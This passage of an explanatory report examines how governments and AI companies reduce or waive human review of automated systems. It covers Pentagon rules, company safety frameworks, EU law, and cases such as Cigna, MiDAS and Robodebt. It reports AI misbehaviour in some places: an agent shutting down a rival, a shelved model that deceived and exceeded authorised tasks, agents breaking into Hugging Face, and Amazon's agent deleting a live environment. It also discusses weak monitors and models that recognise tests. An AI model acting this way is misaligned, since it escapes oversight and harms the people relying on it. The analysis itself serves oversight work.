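In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 that would put the human-judgment standard and the directive's review process into law. These provisions largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

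According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make the standard more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to track failures and near misses. These records could help officials judge whether an earlier waiver had been safe. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

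Putting the standard into statute would also limit waivers. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so it could no longer claim the power to waive the human-judgment standard. Whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive senior review would depend on the final wording. Enforcement would also be a problem, because the draft makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions, and the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

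In late October, Congress was still considering safeguards for autonomous systems, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). The committee's draft will have no legal force unless it is enacted. If Congress drops the safeguards, the human-judgment standard will remain in a directive that the department can rewrite without a vote.

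## How do AI companies accept risk when they reduce human review?

AI companies write most of their own rules for releasing models, so the same company often sets a requirement, judges whether it has met that requirement, and accepts the remaining risk. The rules for the most severe risks are in safety frameworks, which are public policies that describe how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it needs. These frameworks govern whole models rather than single outputs, but human review is one of the safeguards they rely on. Companies also reduce review in a more ordinary way when someone lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer) act without asking first.

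### From test results to a release decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then recommends what to do. The CEO or a designee makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting any residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

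OpenAI therefore has an identifiable risk owner, but what that person accepts is less clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard will hold. If the advisers were 80% sure, the CEO would have no written standard for deciding whether that was enough.

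Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 8, in-house experts draft a report on the risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards and whether the benefits justify it, and colleagues criticise the draft. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its board.

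Sending the criticism along with the decision is a strength, because few of the official forms discussed earlier keep a record of dissent. But the board and the trust normally receive the criticism only after the CEO has decided.

The reports also do not accompany each new model. Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes how the company reviews models before internal use, but outsiders may learn of the risk only after a model has been in use for weeks.

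The policy's rules on changes to safeguards are the most relevant to human review. When a risk report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow that description or to track and report noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Suppose a report says that an engineer approves every change an AI agent makes to a training system, and a manager ends that practice in September. The manager would not need a waiver under this policy, and the public might not hear about the change until the following winter.

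The August report disclosed a lapse of this general kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among the report's contents a section on "an instance of unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". No waiver for this instance is publicly known, so it is better described as a gap in oversight than as an accepted risk.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, tests whether models have reached them, plans how to reduce the risk, and involves outsiders "where required or appropriate". Version 3.1, published in April, added a section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in a newsletter on frontier AI risk, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still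 depends on internal judgment. Version 2.0, since replaced, named internal councils that could approve a plan, so approval did not rest with a single named risk owner.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* called this the most closely watched provision of the 2025 update. OpenAI must first confirm the release. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

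The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when people who want to cause harm can use a rival's model instead. That is sometimes true, but several companies can make the same argument in turn. If five did, and each added 5% to the existing risk, the total would rise by more than a quarter, even though each company could call its own addition small. The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the most useful of the conditions, because outsiders could then add up the increases.

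Anthropic handles competition differently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite separated Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what other companies do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

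Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay in two cases. If it develops a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies when several companies are close in capability and some are careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. Anthropic says it remains free to pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider it.

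Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the risk report when risk across the industry is high and the company's case for continuing depends heavily on what its rivals are doing. Requiring both approvals is sensible because that argument is convenient for the company. A company could adopt both this requirement and OpenAI's condition, which limits how far safeguards can fall.

The rewrite remains contested. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints from AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the company abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including months of restricted access to its Mythos models. According to thezvi, Amodei defends the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. Both Calvin and Amodei can be right, because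 a company can voluntarily make costly decisions and still have fewer obligations than before.

A company can also change a requirement instead of waiving it. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the delay, judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. The extension may well have been the right decision, but it doubled the time allowed for every later round, whereas a waiver would have excused only the late one. Under the current policy, the board must approve such changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish them.

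### The EU's risk-acceptance step

Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) agree to take a formal step called "systemic risk acceptance determination" for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

A company first uses measurable capabilities to define risk tiers for each type of severe harm, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, or by restricting or withdrawing it.

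The code therefore contains no waiver of the kind that US agencies can grant. A company that finds a risk unacceptable cannot proceed on the grounds that stopping would disrupt its operations. But each company writes its own acceptance criteria, so a lenient company could accept a risk that a stricter one would reject. The code also does not fix the size of the safety margin, so a company could be lenient there too.

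The company must explain its decision in a model report to the EU's AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, describes the safety margins in detail, and records how the company decided to proceed, including any role outside evaluators played. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This list is particularly useful for human review, because a company that relied on engineers to check an agent's work could include the loss of those engineers as a condition. Anyone cutting the team later would then know that the earlier risk acceptance had lapsed.

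The public sees less than the AI Office does. Companies publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of its safety and security framework under the code. OpenAI says that this document and its Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Having two overlapping documents can make it hard to tell which promises are binding. Calvin raised a related objection to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, saying that it was weaker than the company's main policy and had no binding provisions on internal use of models.

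### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In May 2026, it reviewed the February risk report and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026). METR then prepared an updated review because it expected the report to change.

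The August report addressed whether Anthropic's own models might deceive people or sabotage the company's work. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In one controlled test where agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as automated monitoring, restricted environments and reviews of code changes would probably stop much of the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and may recognise tests more often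 than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree in October that the risk as of July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version also led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

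Anthropic's "low" risk rating depends on its models' limited ability to act unnoticed, which is a much weaker basis for accepting the risk than the word "low" implies. If a benefits office's software is safe because it can only draft letters, the office has to reconsider when the software gains the power to stop payments, even if nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic's acceptance should likewise expire when its models become better at acting unnoticed. A company that took the rating as proof that its safeguards worked could cut human review just as that limit was disappearing.

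The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They were not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers said they did not change their conclusions.

METR had much better access for a later review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, a week before the date for which METR assessed the models. One of its reasons was that AI tools might only be offsetting a slowdown in other sources of progress. Still,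 a company that can change a threshold and then judge whether its own models have crossed it has a power much like reclassification.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if it has heavily redacted the risk report and concluded that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. The trust can request a review in other cases and must approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted report, which gives them a chance to object.

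One of METR's November findings was that AI had helped roughly double the pace of development at Anthropic. The company redacted the most important evidence for this finding on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redaction frustrated critics who already doubted whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, so they probably understood the evidence well, but everyone else has to trust their account of it.

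### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI recently declined to accept a risk. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

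That second fault matters for human review because a user who lets an agent work alone relies on it to stop at the edge of its task. An agent that does not stop needs someone watching. OpenAI could have released the model with tighter approval requirements as a compensating control, but these could have failed in the cases where they mattered, because a model that also misleads its user might describe its actions inaccurately when it asks for approval.

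The decision shows that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a product that has a release date, which is good evidence that they are more than a formality. It does not show how safe a model must be for OpenAI to release it. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had to be than the rejected model, because OpenAI has not published a record that would let them compare the two.

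Using a model internally still carries risk when a company withholds it from release. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an evaluation, and California has sued OpenAI over the attack. A complete record of a decision to withhold a model would therefore cover whether staff may keep using it, for what purposes, and who would check its work.

### Letting an agent act without asking

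Most decisions to reduce review of an AI agent never reach a chief executive. A coding agent, for example, reads files, writes code and runs commands. By default, it may ask the user for approval before doing something that could cause damage. The user can usually also approve a whole class of actions in advance, or let the agent proceed without asking.

Such a setting may reduce review as much as a signed waiver would, but it typically creates none of the paperwork.

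| Part of the record | Anthropic's risk report | EU model report | Agent approval setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining risk | For each threat and overall | Acceptability, with a safety margin | Usually none |
| Who decided | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | How the company reached the decision | At best, the account that changed the setting |
| Reason | Whether benefits justify the risk | Why the risk is acceptable | Usually none |
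| When to look again | Next report, within six months | When stated conditions no longer hold | Often no date |

A hobbyist can reasonably reduce human review of an agent working on a copy of a personal website, because the hobbyist bears any harm and can restore the files. An employee who does the same for an agent that can reach a customer database may be accepting a risk for thousands of people without the authority to do so. A manager who later looks for the decision may find only that someone switched an option on.

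Anthropic has published some of the best data on how people use these settings. It reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of approval requests, when it introduced an automated alternative to them. The high approval rate does not show whether users were careless or most requests were harmless, and the same uncertainty applies to caseworkers who rarely overrule their software.

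Many users stop approving each action an AI agent takes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

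Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, and watching may be a better use of a skilled programmer's attention. In the terms used earlier, these users have moved from prior approval to live monitoring with power to stop. But live monitoring only works if someone is looking. An interruption after the agent has deleted a file may be too late, and the figures do not show how many users were at their desks during the longest tasks. People who use an agent hundreds of times may also differ from those who give up early, so the comparison cannot prove that experience caused the change.

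Anthropic's automated alternative is a compensating control that uses a second AI model to block actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic reported that the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the system replaces. Catching most overreach is a large improvement for someone who had already turned off all approvals, but it could be a step backwards for someone who read every request carefully. An organisation choosing between the system and human review would need to know how many of the same 52 actions its own staff would have stopped, which is harder to find out than the software's error rate.

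### An outage at Amazon

A disruption at Amazon's cloud business shows how granting a permission can remove a review without anyone appearing to decide to remove it. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a February 2026 report in the Financial Times. The newspaper reported that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally have been required.

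Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also said the incident affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

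The two accounts differ on how much to blame the AI, but in both, a person with too much access passed that access to an agent, and no second person had to review the change. If Amazon is right that the permissions were a mistake, nobody accepted the risk of working without that review. No waiver is known, and a waiver process would have been useless unless someone had first noticed that the review was missing.

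Amazon afterwards introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, along with other safeguards. This restored a second person's judgment where a mistake could reach customers, and left engineers free to use the agent elsewhere. The rule also adds fairly little work, because a programmer makes far fewer changes to live systems than an agent makes to test code. A reviewer might not have caught this particular error, but a colleague could be expected to question a proposal to delete a working environment.

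### The Pentagon's rule for AI-written code

A US Department of Defense instruction on software development that took effect on September 8, 2026 similarly requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department encourages using AI for coding but treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". Developers remain fully accountable for the code.

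Unlike with the usual agent settings, a programmer cannot remove the approval by trusting the agent more, because the requirement depends on what the code does. A change to the colour of a button can go through ordinary checks, but a change to the software that controls when a missile may arm needs a person's approval, however good the agent's record is. The instruction also requires all AI-generated code to undergo the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code, according to MeriTalk.

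Teams must record which models and versions they used to write or test software, and any significant datasets. If investigators later find that one version of a model tends to introduce a certain flaw, they can use these records to look for other software it helped write, whereas few agent settings leave such a useful record.

The rule could still lead to review in name only. Suppose an agent writes 5,000 lines of safety-critical code in a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. Checking it all would take almost 17 hours. A team with one reviewer would have to slow the agent down, hire more people or approve code that nobody had properly read, and only the first two would serve the rule's purpose. Making developers accountable gives them a reason to resist approving unread code, provided their managers give them time to read it.

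Someone also has to decide which functions are critical, and a team behind schedule has a reason to define "critical" narrowly. Because the requirement is only department policy, the Barrier Removal Board may be able to waive it.

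## Which human reviews can an organisation not waive for itself?

An organisation can waive a requirement it set for itself, such as the Pentagon's rule on AI-written code, but not a legal duty or a right that belongs to someone else. Suppose the invented benefits office's staff manual tells caseworkers to check every suspension. The director can have them check a 5% sample instead. But if a statute gives each claimant the right to have a person reconsider a suspension, the director cannot waive that right, and the office breaks the law whenever it refuses to reconsider one.

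Manuals often include legal duties without identifying them as such, so a manager may waive a paragraph of the manual without realising that a statute requires what it describes. Legal duties usually have exceptions too, but lawmakers decide what they are and who may use them. Some exceptions need the affected person's consent, and others need a regulator's permission or a further law.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

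Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan or stopping a benefit. The article is worded as a right, but the lawyer Thomas Helbing interprets it as a prohibition in principle in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*. The EU's Court of Justice took the same view in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, so an organisation cannot wait to see whether anyone objects.

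Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions that allow software to decide alone in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or EU or national law authorises it.

Consent is the exception that most resembles a waiver, but it comes from the affected person, not a manager. Under both the consent and contract exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. A lender could therefore let software refuse loans without prior human review, but a member of staff would have to review a refusal if the applicant asked.

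A benefits office would probably have to rely on the third exception, for decisions authorised by law, because consent must be freely given and a claimant who needs the money for rent is in no position to refuse. Such a law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human review to be one of them. A parliament may therefore be able to remove a review that the office could not. The rules are tighter for health data, which the office needs for disability claims. It may base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

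An office also cannot escape Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and an organisation cannot fabricate human involvement to avoid the rule. In the SCHUFA judgment, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Having a person make the final decision may therefore not be enough if the software's output has largely determined the result.

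The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By spring, a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### Residual risk and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. Most of these fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

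*Article 9*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's rule on risk management, requires a provider to reduce risks until it judges the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. This required risk acceptance does not exempt the provider from any obligation. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if the residual risk is not acceptable.

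The Act does not define "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes interpreting the word using older ideas, including the test that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which the UK Ministry of Defence also uses. The wording of Article 9 may be stricter than that test in one respect. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", a phrase that does not mention cost. Providers must also test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand.

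The European Commission's *Article 14* separately requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

None of this requires a person to approve every decision. The invented office could argue that reviewing a 5% sample, together with a way to halt changes to payments, matches the risk. It would struggle to argue this for decisions to cut off a claimant's whole income, because reviewing a sample leaves most wrong decisions in place.

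The deployer has less freedom than Article 14 alone suggests, because the European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the instructions require a caseworker to approve each suspension, the office cannot drop that step by having its director accept the risk. It would first have to persuade the provider to reassess the system. Nominal review should also fail the support requirement, because an officer with a few seconds per file lacks the necessary support.

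A deployer may also lack the information it needs to oversee a system properly. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on questions that providers could use to check hiring software against the Act, concentrating on software built on another company's general-purpose model. The provider of the hiring software is responsible for complying but may not be able to get the technical details from the model's developer. The recruiter who is supposed to question a candidate's score then has even less information, and a waiver signed by the recruiter's employer would not supply what is missing.

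Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are presumably meant to stop the second person from just endorsing the first one's answer, though two people looking at the same misleading pair of photographs could still make the same mistake.

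The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the exception depends on a law, a police chief who is short of staff cannot invoke it alone. But a wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a country that uses the exception broadly will remove the check where people have most to lose. Even then, police who search recorded footage for a suspect may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

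### Exemptions from the AI Act's duties

A provider can avoid the oversight duties by finding that its system is not high-risk, much as US agencies can reclassify a high-impact use. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses falls outside the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions. It must also meet one of four conditions:

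- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished
- it detects departures from past decision patterns, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

The provider makes this finding itself, in what the law firm Freshfields calls a self-declaration. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines would let a component of a larger high-risk system qualify only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. For example, a company could not split a hiring tool into a "reader" and a "ranker" and exempt the reader if its summaries determined the ranking.

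The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour. Most software that assesses benefit claims is therefore probably ineligible. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning, give the documentation to regulators on request and enter the system in an EU database.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the duty to register but reduced the information providers must enter. Among other items, it removed a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk. The public will still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why the provider believes the condition is met. US agencies, despite the weaknesses described earlier, are supposed to publish a justification.

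Article 46 is the closest thing in the Act to an emergency waiver. It lets a market surveillance authority, which is a public regulator, allow a high-risk system onto the market before it has gone through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The grounds include public security and the protection of life and health, according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system first, but they must then request permission without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

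Even this permission does not waive human oversight. The regulator may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. The permission temporarily lifts the procedure for proving compliance. The US Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive a check on autonomous weapons without removing the underlying duty, but in that case the department gives permission to itself.

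The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national regulators were not ready, but it left the text of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, policing and benefits | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
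| Older systems intended for public authorities | By August 2, 2030 in any case |

The third row could matter for human review. For example, a private insurer that started using a system in 2026 and dismissed its reviewers in 2029 might argue that the Act still did not apply, because it had changed its staffing and not the system's design. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply, because it already covers both old and new systems.

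The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it will limit some of the Act's duties for products because other EU safety laws protect people equally well. Those duties include risk management and human oversight. The Commission may not reduce the overall level of protection, and a manufacturer cannot decide for itself to limit these duties.

### Medical decisions in California

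California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues to determine whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances. AI and other software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

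The ban on software decisions covers denials but does not mention approvals, so insurers appear to have room to automate approvals. Doing so is a sensible way to save staff time, since a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. An insurer's medical director could not waive the human review of denials by accepting the risk, even with excellent evidence that the software was accurate.

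The law sets no minimum time for a review, and events at the insurer Cigna show why that could be a problem. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the test or procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When they did not match, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that doctors there did not open patients' files and could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds.

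If the reporting is right, this was a nearly pure case of nominal review. A doctor's name was on every denial, so the paperwork appeared to meet rules that require a doctor's decision. No waiver is known, and Cigna would have had little reason to write one, because on paper it had not removed the doctor's review.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx used simple sorting technology, not AI, that it covered common and relatively inexpensive tests and procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so it did not prevent anyone from getting care. That timing reduces the possible harm but does not eliminate it, because a patient may still get the bill.

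Patients filed a proposed class action against Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. They argue, among other things, that their plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead, without deciding whether Cigna had broken the law.

SB 1120 should make 1.2-second reviews much harder to defend in California, since nobody can consider a patient's history in that time. It also lets regulators inspect the software. But health plans in which employers pay workers' medical claims from their own funds generally fall under federal law instead, so many patients in California do not have this protection.

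### Michigan's MiDAS system

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, its automated benefits system, in October 2013. Its failures show what can happen when an organisation removes people who were examining the evidence. Like the Robodebt scheme described below, MiDAS used rule-based automation rather than machine learning, so its failures are not evidence of how accurate a modern AI system would be.

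Before MiDAS, staff investigated suspected fraud and judged whether a claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Under MiDAS, software compared claimants' reports with employers' records. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. A claimant who did not reply within ten days could receive a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency having considered the case, even if the discrepancy came from an employer's clerical error.

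The agency could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The agency collected by seizing tax refunds and part of people's wages, and some of those accused filed for bankruptcy.

The agency's leaders, under Governor Rick Snyder, bought the system from private contractors and allowed it to make fraud findings on its own. The contracts and the system's rules were in writing, but there is no known formal waiver in which an official estimated how many people the software would wrongly accuse and accepted that risk.

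The 93% error rate mentioned earlier came from a partial review. The agency's fuller review, completed in 2017, covered about 62,800 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made about 40,200 of them, and 85% of these were wrong. People had been involved to some extent in the other 22,600, and 44% of those were wrong.

By these figures, the agency wrongly found fraud about 44,000 times. The comparison seems to favour human involvement, although the cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest. But a 44% error rate is still very high, so putting a person back into the process was not enough. Those staff were working with the same records and questionnaires.

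In 2015 the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases on its own, and it later refunded about $21 million. In 2019 a federal appeals court let claimants pursue their claim that the agency had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes one's property. The court did not settle who was liable. In a separate case in 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court held that people could seek money from the state for violations of their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

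The right to notice and a hearing belonged to the claimants, so a waiver would not have protected the agency. It might still have helped, because an official asked to sign off on an estimated number of false accusations would first have had to check how often the software was wrong.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with tax records. When the two differed, compliance officers investigated and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. From 2016, the agency automated most of this work under the scheme later known as Robodebt, and was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week. Recipients now had to prove that they did not owe money, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

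The software's method was wrong. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records showed a total for a longer period. If a recipient did not supply other evidence, the software spread that total evenly. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lose the job and truthfully report no income while on benefits. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. Staff had sometimes used averaging before, but a person reading the file could notice that the job had ended in June.

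Much more was written down than in Michigan. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that using averages in this way did not fit the legislation. An early 2015 briefing to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, indicated that the law would need to change. But the proposal that went to cabinet said no new legislation was needed, and the government approved the scheme in the 2015 budget.

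A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The commission heard evidence from families who linked the scheme to relatives' suicides.

There is no known formal waiver of human review in this case either, and one would have had no legal force. An act of Parliament set the entitlement rules, so neither the minister nor the department could replace a person's actual earnings with an average by accepting the risk of error. Parliament could have changed the rules, but the government never asked it to.

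The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving an A$112 million settlement. The judge called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in public administration. The government had conceded in a 2019 case that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it announced refunds in 2020.

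People could appeal throughout, and some won. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients did not hear of them and the letters continued. Appeals have a serious weakness as the main form of human review, because an appeal can correct one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it, unless someone has the duty to look for a pattern.

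### What a waiver record does in court

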